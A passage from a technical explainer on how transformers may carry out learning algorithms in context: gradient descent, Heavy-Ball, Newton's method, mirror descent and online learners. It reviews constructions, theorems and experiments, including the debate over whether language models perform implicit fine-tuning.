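which adds part of the previous movement to each gradient step. This needs the last two estimates, and both are in the sequence. It also needs a position code for every step, so the design fixes the maximum number of steps.

The model was never shown this method, which converges faster than the gradient descent the model first imitated. However, the theorem covers only a few steps. The number of steps grows as the fourth root of $\log d$, so going from 100 dimensions to a million increases it by only about a third.

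### When further steps make the estimate worse

A learned step can be slightly wrong, and repeating it repeats the mistake. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, calculate the effect for a model with the same layout as Huang and colleagues'. Training adjusts only a matrix $A$ that multiplies the gradient, and it asks for the true weight after a single step. At test time the model applies this step repeatedly, appending each estimate to the sequence. If $S$ is the suitably scaled covariance of the examples and $w^*$ the true weight, the error after $t$ steps is

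$$w^* - w_t = (I - A S)^t\, w^* .$$

Training on too few tasks leaves errors in $A$ that can make $I - AS$ magnify some directions. The first steps still help, but later ones make the estimate worse. The paper calls this overthinking, and it can happen even when the test and training prompts come from the same distribution.

For noiseless labels and more examples than dimensions, their formula for the minimum number of training tasks simplifies to

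$$d\left(1 + \frac{a + 3}{a\,(a - 1)}\right), \qquad a = \frac{n}{d} .$$

In 50 dimensions, the threshold is 175 tasks for prompts with 100 examples and about 79 tasks for prompts with 200. The error falls exponentially with the number of steps above this threshold, but only polynomially at it. Below the threshold, there is a best number of steps to stop at, which increases as the number of tasks approaches the threshold.

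If a prompt has fewer examples than dimensions, no number of steps can recover the whole weight. With half as many examples as dimensions and unlimited training tasks, half the squared error remains. The derivation relies on one condition that Takanami and Pehlevan haven't proved, but their simulations closely match the formula.

Training all the weights produced the same broad pattern, with both linear and softmax attention. In those experiments, the latest estimate could attend to the examples and to earlier estimates, but not to itself. The softmax model improved more slowly, possibly because normalisation limits the size of each step.

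### Latent tokens for online learning

Writing one token per step makes the sequence longer. An online learner can avoid this if a state of fixed size contains everything it needs from the past. In *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep such a state in latent tokens, which hold vectors instead of words. In each round, a two-layer causal decoder reads the state, makes a prediction and receives feedback. The output at the end of the round is then added to the latent token at the start of the next. This works under a causal mask because no information has to travel backwards within a pass.

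They construct two algorithms, neither of which is gradient descent. Weighted majority combines yes-or-no predictions from several experts and multiplies an expert's weight by a constant after each correct prediction. A single latent token stores the logarithms of these weights, so the update only has to add a constant for each expert that was right. Softmax attention then turns the logarithms back into normalised weights. If three experts have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and only the last two predict "yes", the attention head gives "yes" a weight of 3/7.

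The other construction implements tabular Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. One latent token per action stores that action's estimates. Both constructions are exact only in the limit of infinitely sharp attention, although for weighted majority, sharp enough finite attention makes the error as small as desired over any fixed number of rounds. Online gradient descent would fit the same scheme, with $w$ as the state, but Anand and colleagues don't construct it.

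They also trained a small model with one latent token to predict outcomes from four experts, without specifying what the token should contain. After 1,000 rounds its regret, its mistakes minus those of the best expert, was −21.1, compared with 4.9 for weighted majority. The latent token accurately recorded how often each expert had been wrong, which is the state weighted majority needs. But the model used these counts differently, and its votes were closer to those of a Bayesian learner, which can reverse the advice of an expert that is usually wrong. Finding an algorithm's state in a network therefore doesn't show that the network runs that algorithm.

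An otherwise identical model whose state had to be a single token from the vocabulary ended with a regret of 146.1. One token can't hold a list of counts or a weight vector, but a language model could write the numbers out over several tokens. When Anand and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3 keep a short note between rounds, it recorded how often each expert had been right, and its regret fell significantly.

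### Why Newton's method needs fewer layers

The alternative to supplying more steps is to make each step do more. The least squares weight is $S^{-1} b$, where $S$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ and $b$ the average of $y_i x_i$. Newton's iteration improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse $S^{-1}$:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - M S M .$$

Substituting the new $M$ into $I - MS$ gives $(I - MS)^2$, so every iteration squares the remaining error. A gradient step only multiplies it by $I - \eta S$. If Newton's iteration starts from $M = \eta I$, then $k$ iterations give exactly the same weight as $2^k$ gradient steps from zero. In the running case $S = 2.5$ and $b = 3$:

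| Newton iterations | $M$ | Weight $Mb$ | Gradient steps with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.398 | 1.195 | 8 |

A single attention layer can compute an iteration because attention multiplies a value, a key and a query. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, each example's token stores both $x_i$ and $M x_i$. The layer uses $M x_i$ as value and key, and the reading token's input $x_j$ as the query. Averaging over the examples gives $M S M x_j$. The current estimate $M$ appears twice in this product but only once in a gradient step, so the highest power of $S$ roughly doubles with each layer instead of rising by one.

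The next table compares how many steps each method needs, at a condition number of 100, to guarantee a given reduction in the weight's error, whatever the error's direction. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$.

| Method | Thousandfold reduction | Millionfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$ | 688 | 1,375 |
| Gradient descent, best fixed $\eta$ | 346 | 691 |
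| Heavy-Ball, best coefficients | 38 | 73 |
| Newton from $M = S/\lambda_{\max}^2$ | 17 | 18 |
| Newton from $M = I/\lambda_{\max}$ | 10 | 11 |

Doubling the number of correct digits takes twice as many gradient descent steps but only one more Newton iteration. The published constructions start from a multiple of $S$, which takes seven more iterations here than starting from a multiple of the identity. Fu and colleagues give the multiplier as $2/\lambda_{\max}^2$, but it has to be strictly smaller, because at that value the estimate in the steepest direction drops to zero after one iteration and stays there. They report that on inputs whose covariance had a condition number of 100, gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge and Newton's method took 21 iterations.

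Fu and colleagues' construction needs $k + 8$ layers for $k$ iterations, so 17 iterations take 25 layers. The construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) needs $k + 3$ layers, or 20 for 17 iterations, with two heads of linear attention in each layer. The weight-carrying construction would need 689 layers for gradient descent at the learning rate in the table's first row. But Newton's method has to store a $d \times d$ matrix. Giannou, Yang and colleagues store one column of it in each token, which keeps the width at $4d + 3$ entries.

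They also construct a transformer that approximates Newton's method for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. The curvature now depends on the current weight, so the network must invert a new matrix at every step. Each step takes $11 + 2k$ layers, where $k$ is the number of inversion iterations. The MLPs can only approximate the sigmoid and the step size, and their width bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed per step. The error in the final weight is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving the final error multiplies the width bound by 256.

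Both constructions of Newton's method change the tokens of the examples and let them all attend to one another, so neither is for a decoder. Under a causal mask, early tokens would use an estimate of the inverse based on too few examples. A decoder could instead write this estimate after the examples, one column per token, since each new column depends only on the examples and the previous estimate. This would take $d$ tokens per iteration. In 20 dimensions, 17 iterations would need 340 tokens, about half as many as gradient descent with $\eta = 1/\lambda_{\max}$ but nine times as many as Heavy-Ball.

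## Do trained transformers use these constructions?

A single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression learns almost exactly the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. Deeper linear models learn something close to their GD++ variant. For full decoders, most of the evidence concerns the models' predictions, which are much closer to those of least squares than to those of one gradient step or one SGD pass. Researchers still dispute whether language models do anything similar with ordinary text.

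### Why one layer learns a gradient step

The single-layer result has a simple explanation. Take a prompt in the joint format, and let only the examples supply keys and values. From example $i$, one linear attention head reads out a value $a^\top x_i + b\,y_i$ and weights it by a score $x_i^\top C x_q + y_i\, c^\top x_q$, where training chooses the vectors $a$ and $c$, the number $b$ and the matrix $C$. The prediction is the sum of value times score over the examples:

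$$\hat y_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(a^\top x_i + b\,y_i\big)\big(x_i^\top C x_q + y_i\, c^\top x_q\big) .$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives products with no label, one label or two. In the training data, a weight vector $w$ and its opposite $-w$ are equally likely. Switching between them flips the sign of every label and of the correct answer, but leaves the products with no label or two labels unchanged. On average those products can only add error, so the loss is lowest when they vanish. The products with one label combine into

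$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top B\, x_q , \qquad B = bC + a c^\top ,$$

which is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. The architecture therefore leaves the layer with little else that it could usefully do, and training only has to choose $B$.

Two papers from 2023 derive the best $B$. For standard normal inputs and weights, all directions are equivalent, so $B$ is a multiple of the identity and the step is ordinary gradient descent. The best learning rate is the $n/(n+d+1)$ from the previous section. It is below 1 because the inputs in a short prompt don't match the input distribution exactly, and a full step would amplify the mismatch.

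Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. They show that minimising the training loss is the same as bringing the layer's implied weight as close as possible to the ridge regression solution. The layer can't compute that solution exactly, because it requires a matrix inverse, and the closest it can get is one gradient step. Their formula for the learning rate works out to $n/(n + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$ when the gradient is an average over examples, so the optimal step is smaller when the labels are noisier.

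When some directions of the input vary more than others, the best layer has a learning rate for each. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, by Ahn and colleagues, gives the rate for a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ as

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\,\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k} .$$

Suppose two directions have variances of 4 and 1. For prompts with 100 examples, the rates are 0.244 and 0.943, close to the inverse variances of 0.25 and 1. For prompts with 10 examples, they fall to 0.204 and 0.625. The correction is proportionally larger in the direction with less variance, where the distortion from a short prompt matters more.

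These results concern the global minimum of the training loss, which isn't convex, so training could in principle stop somewhere else. According to Mahankali and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient flow on a one-layer linear transformer converges to a global minimum.

| | Inputs | True weight | What the theorem establishes |
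|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues, one layer | $N(0, I)$ | $N(0, I)$ | every global minimum is one gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues, one layer | $N(0, \Sigma)$ | $N(0, \Sigma^{-1})$ | the global minimum is one preconditioned step |
| Ahn and colleagues, one layer | $N(0, \Sigma)$ | $N(0, I)$ | one preconditioned step is a global minimum |
| Ahn and colleagues, two layers, restricted weights | $N(0, I)$ | $N(0, I)$ | two steps with a learning rate per coordinate are a global minimum |
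| Ahn and colleagues, any depth, restricted weights | $N(0, \Sigma)$ | $N(0, \Sigma^{-1})$ | steps preconditioned by multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are critical points |

The single-layer theorems apply to decoders. In Mahankali and colleagues' model, each token attends only to the tokens before it, while Ahn and colleagues' mask only stops tokens from attending to the query. With one layer, the query has the same access to the examples under both masks. The theorems for deeper models do not apply to decoders, because those models let the examples attend to one another in both directions.

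Mahankali and colleagues find that the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss when the labels come from a random neural network instead of a linear function. This holds even though no linear model fits the data well. They suggest that this is because the architecture can't use more complex structure in the labels. The result fits the sign argument above, which doesn't assume linear labels. Finding a gradient step in a one-layer model therefore reveals more about the architecture than about what training discovers.

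### What more layers are for

The theory is much less complete for models with more layers. The last row of the table covers only critical points, where the gradient of the training loss vanishes or becomes arbitrarily small, and these need not be minima. The restriction on the weights also rules out from the start anything except preconditioned gradient steps. In a further theorem, Ahn and colleagues relax the restriction and find a critical point that also changes the inputs from layer to layer. For standard normal inputs, this is GD++. When they trained three-layer models, the weights had the structure that the theorems describe, and the loss at these points was close to zero. They think this suggests that the critical points might be global minima.

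Depth can also serve a purpose other than repeating a gradient step. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compare networks that can pool the same total amount of information from the examples, either in one layer or spread over several. In their regression task, a network pools products of labels and inputs, and each product amounts to measuring the true weight vector in some direction. In a deep network, the directions measured in later layers can depend on the results of earlier measurements.

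If the weight vector has a normal distribution, this flexibility doesn't help. The uncertainty that remains after a measurement depends on which direction the network measured but not on the result, so the network can choose all its measurements in advance, and one layer is optimal. Raj and Reddy contrast this with weight vectors drawn from a binary tree. Each internal node of the tree stands for a coordinate, and each weight vector uses only the coordinates on one path from the root to a leaf. With three levels there are seven coordinates, but only three matter for each prompt. A three-layer network can measure the root, learn which branch to follow, and measure only the nodes on that path, whereas a one-layer network has to choose its three measurements before seeing any results.

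The trained linear attention transformers behaved as the theory predicts. In a test of the mechanism, replacing the internal summary of one prompt with that of another changed the information that later layers collected. So on some tasks, a trained deep network doesn't simply take more gradient steps on a fixed loss.

The claim that one layer is optimal is compatible with the previous sections, where additional gradient steps reduced the error, because the prompts differ in length. Raj and Reddy use standard normal inputs and let the number of examples go to infinity, which leaves no distortion in the inputs for a second step to correct. They also let context tokens share information freely, without a causal mask.

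### Comparing trained and constructed weights

The most direct evidence that training finds a construction comes from von Oswald and colleagues. They trained linear attention layers on prompts of 10 examples, with 10-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Each training step used new tasks, and the loss covered only the query. The constructed layer had one free parameter, its learning rate, which they chose by a line search over 10,000 tasks.

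On 10,000 further tasks, the trained and constructed layers gave nearly the same predictions. They also implied nearly the same weight vector, which one can read off from how the prediction changes with the query's input. But two different mechanisms could still agree this closely, so the paper adds three tests:

- Averaging the weights of the two layers gave a layer with the same loss. Before averaging, the authors only had to correct the scale, since doubling the values and halving the scores leaves the output unchanged.
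- When the inputs or the true weights were larger than in training, both layers got worse by the same amount. Doubling the inputs quadruples the curvature of the loss, so a learning rate tuned to the original range makes the step overshoot.
- Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with a damped step, reduced the loss exactly as repeated gradient descent did.

The trained network and the construction both overshoot on large inputs. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the construction than its success on familiar inputs is, because a network that reached the right answers by another method would not be expected to overshoot in the same way. However, the sign argument shows that a single linear layer could have learned few other methods, so the deeper models are a harder test.

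There the trained models no longer matched plain gradient descent. A layer that ran twice in a loop did better than two gradient steps and instead matched GD++, which adds one number, $\gamma$, for the correction to the inputs. Averaging the trained weights with those of the GD++ construction again left the loss unchanged. A model with five separate layers also matched GD++, but only after von Oswald and colleagues tuned a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging this model's weights with the construction's, using the simple scale correction, raised the loss. The trained model and the construction may still compute in the same way with their weights arranged differently, but the only evidence at five layers is that their predictions match.

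All these models use linear attention and the joint format. With softmax attention and layer normalisation, the agreement was weaker but still good. In the alternating format, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the model's loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position came to depend strongly on the next token but not on the others. Von Oswald and colleagues interpret this as the copying step that brings each input and its label together, which leaves one layer for gradient descent. Training failed when both layers were linear, so the model also needed softmax in its first layer.

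### What larger decoders compute

Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary decoders, with a causal mask, softmax attention and MLPs, to predict every label in a prompt of 40 eight-dimensional examples. The best configuration had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four heads. They compared its predictions with those of least squares, ridge regression, nearest-neighbour methods, one full-batch gradient step and one pass of SGD. They also fitted a linear model to the transformer's outputs on extra inputs and compared that model's weights with those of each method.

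By both measures, the transformer was closest to least squares at almost every prompt length, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01. Neither version of gradient descent matched it nearly as closely. A rough calculation explains the gap for the single SGD pass. Even with the ideal step size from the Kaczmarz method, one pass over eight exact examples in eight dimensions leaves on average $(7/8)^8$, or about 34%, of the squared error in the weight, whereas least squares leaves none. So the large model isn't running the online gradient descent obtained by repeating Akyürek and colleagues' construction from left to right.

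The comparison does not rule out full-batch descent with many steps, however, because the batch method in the test took only one. Many steps from zero lead to the least squares answer, even with fewer than eight examples, when infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Least squares by convention picks the shortest of these vectors, and so did the transformer. Gradient descent from zero converges to the same vector because every step is a combination of the inputs, and the shortest solution is the only exact fit of that form.

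With noisy labels, the model's predictions shifted from least squares to ridge regression. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the true weights, and in each case the ridge penalty that best fit the model's predictions was $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This penalty gives the lowest expected error. It depends on the distribution of the training tasks, so it can't be worked out from the prompt alone. The transformer's weights therefore contain information about the training tasks as well as a procedure for fitting the examples.

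Smaller models behaved differently, even without noise. On prompts with fewer examples than dimensions, the closest match depended on depth:

| Layers | Closest method |
|---|---|
| 1 | one full-batch gradient step, though the fit is poor |
| 2 to 4 | ridge regression |
| 8 or more | least squares |

Akyürek and colleagues call these regimes algorithmic phases. The table is suggestive because a single gradient step is what a very shallow network could compute, but the one-layer model matches that step poorly "in an absolute sense". The switch to ridge regression does not mean that the network inverts a matrix, because stopping gradient descent after a few steps shrinks the weight in much the same way as a ridge penalty, and the comparison included no method that took two to four steps.

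The trained models were also narrower than the ridge construction requires. A hidden size of 16 was enough to come close to ridge regression in eight dimensions, and 32 was enough in 16 dimensions. The construction stores a matrix with $d^2$ entries, which would be 64 entries in the first case and 256 in the second. The trained networks must therefore use a method that needs less width.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes, small networks that try to recover a given quantity from a model's activations, on four-dimensional problems. They probed for the least squares weight and for the sum of each label times its input, which is proportional to the first gradient step from zero and also appears in the ridge formula. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weight around layer 12, mostly from the token of the latest label. That order fits both gradient descent and ridge regression, which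 use the sum to compute a weight. But a nonlinear probe recovered both quantities better than a linear one, whereas the constructions store them as plain entries that a linear probe could read. The results also show only that the activations contain this information, not that later layers use it to make the prediction.

### Models trained to predict the next element

Most of these experiments use prompts made of labelled examples, whereas a language model receives a sequence without separate labels and learns to predict each element from those before it. *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald et al., 2023) studies a setting closer to language modelling. "Mesa-optimisation" means that a trained network runs its own optimisation procedure as it processes its input. Each sequence in the paper follows a hidden linear rule $x_{t+1} = W x_t$, with a new matrix $W$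 for each sequence. According to *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang et al.), von Oswald's paper constructs a causally masked linear layer that predicts the next element with one gradient step on the transitions seen so far, and reports experiments that link trained models to such procedures.

The construction requires each token to contain both $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, so that it can act as a labelled example. Sander, Giryes and colleagues (2024), in *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?*, assume tokens of this kind and ask which weights minimise the next-element loss. They also assume that every $W$ preserves lengths and that all the matrices share the same eigenvectors, so in suitable coordinates each $W$ is diagonal and only rotates each complex entry of the vector. They restrict the trained blocks to multiples of the identity.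 Under these conditions, the layer that minimises the loss takes one gradient step from zero.

This layer sums the gradient over the transitions without dividing by their number, and the same learning rate has to serve every position, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the loss counts only the last position. For sequences of up to $T_{\max}$ elements, the optimal rate is about $3/(2T_{\max})$. On a long sequence, the prediction after $T$ elements is then roughly $3T/(2T_{\max})$ times the correct value. It is half the correct size a third of the way through, correct at two thirds, and 50% too large at the end. When Sander and colleagues drop the assumption that tokens already contain their predecessors, the optimal weights no longer have this form and depend heavily on the position codes.

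Zheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) divide by the number of transitions, which removes this problem. They also study the training of a single causal layer of linear attention, with diagonal matrices $W$ as before and a random first element. They prove that gradient flow converges to the one-step construction if the layer starts from a simple diagonal form and the first element meets a condition on its moments. Independent entries with mean zero satisfy this condition.

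That looks like a success for the gradient descent hypothesis, but the resulting model can be a bad predictor. Suppose the entries of the first element are normal with variance $\sigma^2$. Because $W$ only rotates each entry, an entry that starts with size $|x|$ keeps that size throughout the sequence. After many elements, one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ predicts $\eta x^2$ times the correct value for that entry. The ideal learning rate would be $1/x^2$, which differs from entry to entry and from sequence to sequence. Training has to settle on one number, and it minimises

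$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - \eta x^2)^2\, x^2\big], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2} .$$

Zheng and colleagues prove that the prediction is, on average, a fifth of what it should be, and a longer context does not correct this. By the same formula, the squared error is 40% of the error from always predicting zero. A learning rate of $1/\sigma^2$ would make the average ratio correct, but large entries would overshoot enough to make the error ten times that of predicting zero.

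In the regression task, one step can work well because each example has a new random input, and over a long prompt these inputs cover all directions evenly. Here every element has the same proportions as the first, so a longer sequence doesn't make the coverage more even. If the first element has a single non-zero entry of fixed size, $x^2$ is the same every time and the one-step model recovers the rule. Zheng and colleagues expect deeper or more complex models to overcome the limitation.

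Their convergence result also depends on the starting element. They prove that if it is always a vector of ones, training does not in general converge to an ordinary gradient step. In simulations, the trained matrices had large diagonals but also other non-zero entries, which they describe as roughly a preconditioned step. Simulations with random normal initial weights kept the diagonal structure and gave the same test results as the theory.

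Of these results, *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) comes closest to text, because its sequences consist of discrete tokens. To produce each new token, the generator randomly picks one of the previous few tokens and samples the next token based on it. The probabilities of picking each position are fixed within a sequence but vary between sequences, so the model has to estimate them from the context. The table of which token tends to follow which is the same for every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights. Three-layer softmax models trained from scratch matched the paper's construction of one mirror descent step in prediction accuracy and attention patterns. As in the construction, the transition table could be recovered from the first layer's attention weights.

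In D'Angelo and Flammarion's paper, a five-layer model was about as accurate as two steps of mirror descent. They say this compares only performance and doesn't show that the model runs two steps. On long sequences, some training runs did better than two steps, so the model may use additional structure.

In this task, one step of mirror descent on the context loss is close to the Bayesian optimum for short sequences, and a few more steps bring it closer for long ones. Running the method to convergence minimises that loss and gives the maximum likelihood estimate, which predicts less well, so training a model for accuracy should favour stopping early.

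D'Angelo and Flammarion compute the loss only on the last token, even though the data are sequential. They do this to isolate a single learning rate, since a loss at every position would force the model to compromise, as in Sander and colleagues' analysis. Real language models train on every position, so the experiment is simpler in this respect than the case it is meant to explain.

### The dispute over language models

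In 2022, Dai, Sun and colleagues argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that pretrained language models implicitly perform gradient descent. They proposed that examples in a prompt affect the language model much as fine-tuning on them would, as if the prompt had changed the transformer's own weights. This differs from the constructions, in which the examples train a small model held in the activations.

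"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" used six text classification datasets to test whether in-context learning resembles fine-tuning. For each test question, it recorded the model's internal activations with no examples, with examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the same examples. If the two methods are similar, the examples should push the activations in the same direction in both cases.

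Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the analysis on the same 1.3-billion-parameter models and found problems with the measurements. One similarity score compares the changes in the output of each attention layer. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length one before taking the difference, and this can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and suppose that the prompt adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds an independent random vector $r'$, each with squared length $3\lVert z \rVert^2$. Both new outputs have length $2\lVert z \rVert$, so after rescaling, the two changes are

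$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z \rVert} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r' - z}{2\lVert z \rVert} .$$

Each contains $-z$, and this shared term alone gives a cosine similarity of 1/4. The real models averaged 0.187 with rescaling and 0.102 without it.

Deutch and colleagues also added a baseline, a model with random weights. Such a model can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. The table gives the similarity between the effects of the prompt and of fine-tuning, for the attention outputs without rescaling and for changes in the attention scores. The first four datasets contain short texts to classify, mostly by sentiment, and the last tests whether one sentence follows from another.

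| | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs, trained model | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs, random weights | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores, trained model | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores, random weights | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

For the attention outputs, training makes no overall difference, which removes most of the support this measure gave the original claim. For the attention scores, the trained model averages 0.22 and the random one 0.15, but most of the gap comes from one dataset. Deutch and colleagues regard the baseline as strong evidence against the claim, but note that it doesn't rule out a looser correspondence.

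Their other objection is that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. In a forward pass, each layer's computation depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer's weights comes back through all the later layers, which a forward pass has not yet reached. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of fine-tuning that avoids this dependence on later layers. Each layer predicts the next word using the model's final output matrix and updates its weights only on its own error. Averaged over the six datasets, similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for the attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in the attention scores. These similarities are still low, so even this version describes the effect of a prompt only loosely.

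The constructions avoid this objection because the model they train is shallow. For linear regression, computing the gradient requires only the current error and the inputs, both of which are available at the layer that takes the step. Evidence against implicit fine-tuning therefore doesn't count against the idea that a language model fits a small model to its prompt. Dai and colleagues did not design their tests to check that idea.

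Shen and colleagues' objection about the order of the examples applies to both ideas, but it counts only against procedures that ignore order, so it doesn't count against SGD or a residual-updating network with a causal mask.

More recent work on language models has focused on function vectors, which are internal summaries of a prompt's task. To identify them, researchers copy activations from one prompt into another. If the model then performs the first prompt's task on a new question, the copied activations contain a function vector. Raj and Reddy report that these vectors consistently appear in the middle layers of models with billions of parameters, across different families. Function vectors and gradient descent overlap as explanations of in-context learning, although Raj and Reddy treat them as separate. In a weight-carrying construction, the estimate $w$ in the query's token would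 pass the copying test, because it produces the first prompt's predictions for any new input. A residual-updating construction would fail, because the query's token holds only the prediction for its own input. Function vectors in language models are therefore compatible with gradient steps on a stored weight, but equally compatible with any other way of computing such a summary.
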